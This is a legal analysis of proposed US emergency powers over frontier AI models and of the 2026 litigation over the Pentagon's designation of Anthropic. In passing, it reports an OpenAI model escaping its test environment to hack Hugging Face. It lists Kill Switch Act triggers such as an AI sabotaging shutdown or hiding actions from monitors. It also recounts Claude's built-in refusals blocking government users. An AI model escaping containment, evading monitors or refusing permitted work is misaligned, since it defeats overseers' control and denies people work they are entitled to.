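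The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a mass-casualty or billion-dollar disaster. On a literal reading, a risk can be imminent even if the disaster is years away, so the word "imminent" barely narrows the definition.

A court would probably resist that reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a chemical weapons law against a woman who had spread irritants on the mailbox and door handles of her husband's lover. The statute's definition of "chemical weapon" was broad enough to cover this, but the Supreme Court also considered the term's ordinary meaning and overturned the conviction. A judge could likewise read "imminent" risk to mean one that might cause harm soon. Congress could settle the point by borrowing from the federal surface mining law, whose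 test is whether serious harm is likely before the operator can fix the problem.

The severity threshold narrows the power. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a mostly favorable analysis that first appeared on the Canary Institute's blog, points out that developers must report any loss of control over a model, even a harmless one, while the emergency power requires a catastrophic risk. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To issue an order, the Secretary would have had to find a material risk that the model would cause something far worse. The bill excludes falls in share prices from the $1 billion threshold.

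The compute threshold also limits Section 8, which wouldn't cover a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however dangerous it turned out to be.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment that applies them must come first. But the section doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so the Secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

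The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can disregard the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill creates that official's post in a single line of its definitions. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the bill provides no money for the office and no power to subpoena documents. The Under Secretary can order an extra audit of the largest developers, but for others the Secretary might have to rely on whatever the company chose to put in an incident report, and an order based on that alone would be hard to defend.

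### What an order contains and whom it binds

Every order must identify the developer and the model, and describe with reasonable particularity the conduct or circumstances that create the risk. It must also set out the restrictions, a timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger with a fix, the order must describe the fix. The Secretary can still issue an order when no fix exists.

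These requirements are a large improvement on the 2024 model act, under which the Administrator could halt frontier AI work in general without identifying a dangerous model. They also give a court something to review. If an order named a weak safeguard and the developer repaired it as the order described, the Secretary would need a new reason to keep the order in force.

An order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. This resembles the rule for court injunctions. A cloud company that kept running a suspended model for its developer would be bound once it knew about the order, but a stranger who had downloaded an open model and was running it independently would not. An order against an open model could therefore stop its developer from distributing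 more copies, but couldn't stop people from using the existing ones.

An order normally covers any modified version of the model, so the developer can't avoid it by making small changes. It also covers models developed later that learn in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs. This stops a company from copying a dangerous ability into a new model with a different name, but it could also apply to a safer successor. The Secretary wouldn't have to find that the successor was dangerous, and the developer would have to ask for an exemption.

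### From a provisional order to a final one

Section 8 provides for provisional orders, which let the Secretary act quickly, and final orders, which require the full written finding.

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act first, but must explain why in writing and offer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterward.
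2. The Secretary issues the provisional order on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. No technical assessment is necessary.
3. The developer has 10 days from service to apply for an expedited hearing.
4. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application.
5. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
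6. The Secretary can replace it with a final order only while it is still in force, and only after deciding the hearing or, if the developer didn't ask for one, after the 10 days have passed.
7. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts.

Missing the 45-day limit has a consequence for the government, unlike missing the deadlines in the Romney bill. Suppose a developer applies for a hearing on day 10. The Secretary's decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against similar activity without materially different facts.

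The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and the developer gets a hearing only on the provisional order. A developer could therefore spend a year under successive renewals, each based on new evidence, without another hearing.

A developer could apply to have an emergency order lifted. The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the stated conditions or to the extent that the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore challenge an excessive order from the first day by arguing that blocking one feature would be enough. The Secretary has 14 days to answer an application. After refusing one, the Secretary can summarily reject the next unless it rests in substantial part on new facts, so a developer has good reason to prepare its first application carefully.

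The Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order within three days, but need only publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. So the public might not learn the reasons for a 45-day shutdown until it was over.

### The hearing

Before the hearing, the developer gets access to all the information the Secretary relied on. The bill has no exception for classified information, whereas the court in *Ralls*, the wind farm case, required disclosure only of unclassified evidence. If an intelligence agency refused to let the developer see a report, the Secretary would have to justify the order without it.

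The Secretary has the burden of proof and must support the order with "adequate evidence," which the bill doesn't define. Federal contracting rules use the same standard for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. A court might adopt that definition, which would let the Secretary win without showing that the danger was more likely than not.

The bill also doesn't require a decision "on the record", so the APA's rules for trial-type hearings wouldn't apply. The Secretary can choose who presides, and the developer has no express right to cross-examine the government's evaluators. The Secretary who issued the order also makes the final decision. That alone wouldn't make the process unconstitutional, because in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge his case. But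 a developer could reasonably doubt that a Secretary who had told Congress that a catastrophe was imminent would admit to a mistake a month later.

### Closing the courts for 45 days

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and handle the case as fast as possible. The losing side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order remains in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

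Provisional orders get much less review. Under the bill, they aren't final agency action, and courts can't review or suspend one until a final order replaces it. If the Secretary shut down a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, no court could decide whether it had been arbitrary.

Requesting a hearing can delay a developer's lawsuit. Without a request, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11, and the developer can then sue immediately. A request could extend the wait to 45 days. Skipping the hearing is risky, though, because the Secretary could still leave the provisional order in place for the full period, and the court would see only the government's evidence.

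An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to argue that closing the courts for 45 days denies due process. It is less clear whether the exception covers an argument that the Secretary had no good reason to skip notice in a particular case, but courts would probably hear that argument too, because they read limits on constitutional claims narrowly, as *Webster v. Doe* shows.

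If an official takes federal action against a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk without following section 8, another clause makes the action unenforceable and lets the developer sue. A developer could argue that this clause covers a defective provisional order, such as a second one based on the same facts. The government would reply that the ban on reviewing provisional orders has only one exception, for constitutional claims. The government's reading fits the text better, but it would leave nobody to enforce the rule against repeated orders.

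The best precedent for the government is *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which beef dealers were prosecuted for selling meat above wartime price limits. Congress had sent all challenges to the limits to a special court, which couldn't suspend the limits while a case was pending. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement and held that the dealers couldn't contest the limits at trial because they hadn't used the special court. Section 8 similarly stops a developer from contesting a final order when the government sues to enforce it.

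The dealers in *Yakus*, however, had a court where they could seek review. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order under section 8 faces up to 10 years in prison, even if the order is provisional and no court has been able to review it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't base a conviction on an agency's decision if the defendant had no meaningful chance of judicial review. An executive charged with defying a provisional order that later lapsed would have a strong argument under that case.

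Congress could avoid most of this by letting the district court suspend a provisional order when a developer makes a strong showing that the order has no basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, wants the government to have an emergency power for threats that existing standards do not yet address, but would make that power "subject to prompt judicial review".

### When the government may act before a hearing

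Four Supreme Court cases set most of the law on when the government may act first and hold a hearing later. Section 8 largely meets the standards in those cases, but it has some weak points.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry were rotten and demanded them for destruction. The storage company wanted a hearing first, arguing that the frozen poultry could wait. The Supreme Court ruled for the city. It let the legislature decide whether food that might poison people could wait for a hearing, and set no deadline for a later one. But the owner could sue after the destruction, and the inspectors would lose unless a jury agreed that the food was bad. A court would give Congress at least as much discretion to allow action before a hearing against an AI model that might help someone release a pathogen. However, section 8 gives a developer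 a weaker review of the evidence than the poultry owner had, because a judge would ask only whether the Secretary had been reasonable.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the closest match. A federal law required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Court upheld these orders because the criteria were specific enough to control officials' discretion, and it noted that any emergency program will make occasional mistakes. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and challenge a refusal in court. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held an informal hearing.

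Section 8 defines "imminent" more vaguely than the mining law does, and its relief is slower. The fastest response a developer could demand is a decision within 14 days on an application to lift the order, and it couldn't challenge a refusal in court while the order was provisional. The government would answer that it can inspect a mine in a day, while testing a frontier model takes weeks. That justifies a slower final decision, but it is a weaker reason to keep a judge from reviewing an obviously unfounded order sooner.

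*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness racing trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a stimulant. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a full hearing first, because the state had an interest in honest races, relied on a laboratory result, and presumed trainers responsible for their horses. Investigators had also let him give his side. But state law set no deadline for the later hearing, so he could easily have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault. The Court held that the hearing must begin and end without appreciable delay.

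Section 8 meets that requirement better than the New York law did, because the Secretary must decide within 30 days of an application. But it allows an order on weaker initial evidence, since a provisional order needs no test result and no one outside the department has to confirm the danger. A referral from a licensed auditor with access to the model would come closest to the laboratory report in *Barchi*, and a court would be much more comfortable with an order based on such a referral than with one based on a news story.

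*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) supports the government on the timing of hearings. A federal agency suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court unanimously upheld this schedule after weighing the harm that delay did to the banker, the agency's reasons for the delay and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. It gave the indictment considerable weight because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

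The maximum wait under section 8 is about half as long as in *Mallen*, but an AI company could permanently lose customers if its leading model were unavailable for 45 days, and no grand jury finding supports the order. A court would very likely uphold section 8 as a whole, but an individual order would be at more risk if the Secretary had skipped notice, done no technical assessment and used most of the 45 days. A sensible Secretary would order at least a short assessment and let the developer respond within a day or two, even when the bill doesn't require it.

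### Keeping other officials from acting

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Supporters of a federal statute had complained about improvised restrictions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticized the June 2026 export controls on an Anthropic model because the government had used powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process. Bullock was commenting on the 269-page draft that preceded the Act, which did not include section 8.

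The clause might not have prevented those controls. It applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. An official could avoid it by citing foreign policy, or by claiming that the model would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. The official would then have more freedom to act against the smaller danger than against the larger one. Models below 10^26 operations aren't frontier models, so the clause wouldn't protect their developers. Congress could close both gaps by extending the clause to any federal restriction on a general-purpose AI model that is based on the model's capabilities.

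*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raises the opposite concern, that the clause makes Commerce the only agency able to act against a dangerous model, although it has little experience with emergencies. If a model attacked a hospital network, cybersecurity officials, the FBI and perhaps the Pentagon would also respond. The clause is probably less of an obstacle than this suggests, because it covers limits on a developer's own activities, so agencies could still defend networks and investigate crimes. But section 8 has no rules for coordinating the agencies, and seizing a developer's servers to stop an attack could lead to a lawsuit over which power the government had used.

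The same analysis finds the early warning system too small. Only the auditors must refer dangers to the Secretary, and they cover roughly five companies. Incident reports from other developers go to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on, and the Secretary has no duty to act on any of them. Employees could fill some of this gap, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* instead says that employees can report incidents, since any member of the public can, but that the bill doesn't protect their jobs if they do.

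Other reactions were more favorable. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes. FAI, a technology think tank, singled out the emergency power as unique.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan still showed no action since the bill's referral to committees in July.

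### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill, which has not passed, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

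The order in this bill depends on an event in the past. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
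- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the emergency power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary couldn't issue an order until something had gone wrong, even if government testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. It is also broader, because a model hiding one action from a monitor would be enough for an order even if nobody was harmed.

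The definition also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Roll Call, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced hacking. A company in that position would argue that the attack wasn't a covered incident. The government would reply that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment. That seems the better reading, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to effects that stay inside the test.

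| Question | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from the technology |
| Must the developer get notice first? | Yes, unless the danger is too imminent | No |
| When does an order expire? | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | No expiry date |
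| How can the developer contest it inside the agency? | Hearing and decision within 30 days of applying | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days |
| What if the agency doesn't answer? | Provisional order lapses | Petition fails |
| When can a court step in? | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | Immediately, on a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| What is the maximum civil penalty for defying an order? | $10 million a day, through a lawsuit | $20 million a day, imposed by the Secretary |

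The cost test probably covers some models that the FRONTIER Act does not. At the chip price and speed used above for the 2025 model act, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. That number of operations will rise over time, but the Secretary must update the definition by rule every year.

The Kill Switch Act would let a company get to court faster, and the court could suspend an order while it considered the case. But the company would have much less to show the judges, because the bill gives it no hearing on the order, no access to the government's evidence and no written explanation, although the Secretary must report to Congress. An appeals court doesn't hear witnesses, so it would have to judge the order on the department's file. If the file contained no reasons, the court could send the matter back to the department, but the model might stay off the market in the meantime.

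These omissions would make the Kill Switch Act more vulnerable than section 8 under the due process cases. The 5-day deadline for answering a petition is as short as the one in *Hodel*, but an official can deny the petition by not responding. The trainer in *Barchi* was entitled to a prompt hearing after his suspension, and a denial without a response doesn't provide one. The past incident also doesn't prove that any danger remains. A developer that found and repaired the fault within an hour could still face an order, and the bill includes no procedure for lifting one.

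The bill requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court could use those words to reject a complete shutdown ordered over a minor fault that had already been repaired. Adding an expiry date and a prompt hearing with access to the evidence would deal with most of the other problems. The FRONTIER Act has language the sponsors could copy.

The Secretary would impose the penalties after notice and a hearing inside the department. Because the penalties are plainly meant to punish, a company facing $20 million a day would have a strong claim to a jury trial under *Jarkesy*. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for the penalties.

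Safety groups welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "commonsense safeguard", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their own systems. Rep. Ted Lieu's office later pressed for passage in 2026, citing continuing hacks by AI agents.

The two House bills could conflict if Congress passed both as written. An order from Homeland Security that relied substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk would violate the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention section 8. The Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress can't force a later one to use particular words, so the outcome might depend on which bill passed last. The sponsors would do better to give this power to one department.

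### The Senate draft and later House plans

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to two Senate aides. A company could challenge a block in federal court. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the talks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

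The text of the senators' proposal was not public in mid-September, so the most important legal details were unknown. Blocking a release harms a company less than ordering it to withdraw a product already on sale, so a court would accept a slower hearing for a blocked release. The reported right to sue would add little, because companies can already sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) unless Congress removes that right. It would matter more if the senators let the court decide afresh whether a model is unsafe, or required a ruling within a set number of days.

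On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Later that month, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. The coalition also wanted models evaluated before companies use them internally. A power limited to blocking releases wouldn't cover internal use. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

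In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The next House plan came on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, announced an outline by Jacobs, a California Democrat; Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican; and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. As an outline, it has no operative clauses for a court to interpret, and its sponsors will probably have to introduce any bill in the next Congress.

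## How courts reviewed government action against Anthropic in 2026

No court has interpreted the emergency provisions in these bills, but in 2026 two federal courts reviewed urgent government action against a frontier developer under older laws. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A judge in California ruled one version of that decision unconstitutional, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another. In June the government also put export controls on two Anthropic models, under a law that allows much less judicial review.

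### The dispute over terms of use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history.

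In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

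The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a post on social media. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. After these posts, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

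### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes that sound alike but differ in ways that mattered in court.

| Question | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What is the risk? | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
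| Must the company get notice first? | The statute doesn't require it | Yes, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Must the Secretary find that less intrusive measures won't do? | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing |
| Where can the company sue? | A federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It had known for months that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had no chance to answer the risk memo before either designation took effect. It received the section 4713 determination only on March 19, according to Anthropic's opening brief (2026). The company asked the Pentagon to reconsider and received an answer in early June, three months after the designation. It then filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit combined with the first, according to the docket in the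 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts disagreed from the start. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, MeriTalk reported. The court agreed to hear the case quickly but did not rule on it until 200 days after the petition, by which time the 180 days for removing Claude would have run out.

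### The California ruling

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

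Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that the dispute was about a contract, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was unconvinced, because the same restrictions had caused no alarm for two years. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

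The government asked the court to apply the more lenient test used when officials discipline public employees or drop contractors. Lin held that this test didn't apply because the orders went far beyond choosing a vendor, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. A licensing agency regulates developers rather than buying from them, so courts would probably also apply the stricter test if a developer claimed that a license refusal was retaliation.

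On due process, Lin followed a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, Hesai challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the listing harmed Hesai's reputation and took away its right to compete for some government contracts, and that together these harms deprived it of liberty. Unless the government had a specific reason for urgency, it had to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before acting.

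Notice would have mattered to Anthropic because the memo was based on a technical mistake. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence in court showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government dropped the claim about deployed models and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. But the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, so that danger gave it no reason to skip notice.

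Lin also found that the designation violated section 3252, which she read as applying to covert sabotage, not to a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file discussed any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department had used one from Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because a proper assessment might have changed the Secretary's mind.

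Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael had produced the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin admitted the email as evidence, although it was not in the agency's record, because the record already contained strong signs of bad faith.

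Two of Lin's rulings on final agency action would matter in a licensing dispute. She treated Hegseth's post banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic as a final action, although the government argued that he couldn't have meant it because he had no power to issue it. She also held that eight other agencies violated section 558(b) of the APA, which forbids sanctions without legal authority, when they cut off Anthropic on the President's instructions. But the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access only "until further guidance", and Lin ruled that this and similar steps by four other agencies were not shown to be final. A licensing agency could use the same wording to hold up a developer without giving it a decision to challenge.

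Lin canceled the designation and ordered a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully. A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The section 4713 designation was still in force, and Lin had no power over it. The government was expected to appeal her ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

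### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

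Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and found them much less significant. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some prompts, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

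The statutes' different wording explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. A supplier that builds refusals into its model fits section 4713's language more easily than the idea of an enemy saboteur. Deference to the Secretary explains more of the disagreement, since the majority concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job and that he had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution.

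The courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. That reasoning fits an exclusion under section 4713 reasonably well, since the section concerns only what the government buys, but it would fit poorly with Hegseth's ban on all private dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government no longer defended. Katsas also held that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair chance to contest it, satisfied due process. Section 4713 lets the Secretary delay notice in urgent cases, but Lin had found no urgency in a dispute that had lasted for months.

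Judge Karen Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer had argued there that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, a less intrusive step than applying a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). That argument has force because the statute requires the Secretary to rule out milder measures. In the California case, the government answered that ending its own contracts wouldn't keep Claude out of work done by subcontractors.

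Critics focused on how far the majority's reading could extend. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group, warned of uncertainty for every contractor in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The concern is fair because many software suppliers limit what customers may do with their products, though few can make the product itself refuse.

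On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

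The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling makes this petition stronger than most.

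### The June export controls

In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them within the month. Bullock complained that Anthropic got no due process. That complaint applies to export control law in general, which gives companies few procedural rights.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Congress exempted the department's work under that law from nearly all of the APA, including the sections on hearings, licenses and lawsuits. Commerce can therefore impose a new license requirement without asking for public comment, and can do so by notifying a single company. A company can't ask a court to decide whether the requirement is arbitrary.

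Commerce's own regulations provide some procedural protections. The department must normally decide an export license application within 90 days or refer the dispute to the President. Before refusing a license, it must explain its reasons and give the applicant 20 days to respond. A refused applicant has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, who may hold an informal hearing but doesn't have to. The applicant can't use this appeal to challenge the regulation itself. The 2018 law guarantees a trial-type hearing only when Commerce imposes a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of export privileges.

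Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and claims that officials acted entirely outside their powers. The second kind rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that the law didn't allow restrictions on human rights grounds. The D.C. Circuit refused an injunction because the company had not shown that Commerce violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

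Anthropic would have had little to gain from suing over the export controls in June. They lasted no more than four weeks, which is how long the D.C. Circuit had taken to decide whether to suspend the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic could have claimed retaliation, but it would have needed evidence of motive as strong as the February posts. OpenAI had even less to challenge when the administration asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, because a request isn't an order. A company could still sue over a request if it could prove that officials had threatened it.

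Export controls can also restrict business inside the United States. Sharing controlled technology with most foreign citizens counts as an export even if they live in the country. A developer that can't check the citizenship of its staff and users might have to limit access for everyone, which would have much the same effect as a refused license.

### What carries over to a license refusal

Anthropic's cases are an imperfect guide to licensing, mainly because the government was acting as a customer. No company has a right to sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic could keep selling Claude to the public after the designation. A refused license would shut a model out of the whole market. The developer would therefore have a larger interest under the *Mathews* test, and judges would have less reason to defer than they had in a case about the military's own equipment in wartime. But Anthropic already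 had clearances and contracts to lose, while a first-time license applicant may have no protected interest.

The choice of court affected both the evidence considered and the speed of review. A district court can consider sworn statements on constitutional claims, and Lin learned from such statements how Claude runs on Pentagon systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, like section 4713, would send developers straight to the D.C. Circuit. It would not guarantee them a hearing beforehand to put such evidence in the agency's record. The FRONTIER Act would use the district court in Washington, which suits these disputes better.

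A licensing law should also have one court hear all challenges to a stop order, whichever statute officials cite. Anthropic won in California but remained excluded because the Pentagon had made a parallel decision under another law. A clause requiring officials to combine related orders in one proceeding would prevent this without limiting what they can do in an emergency.

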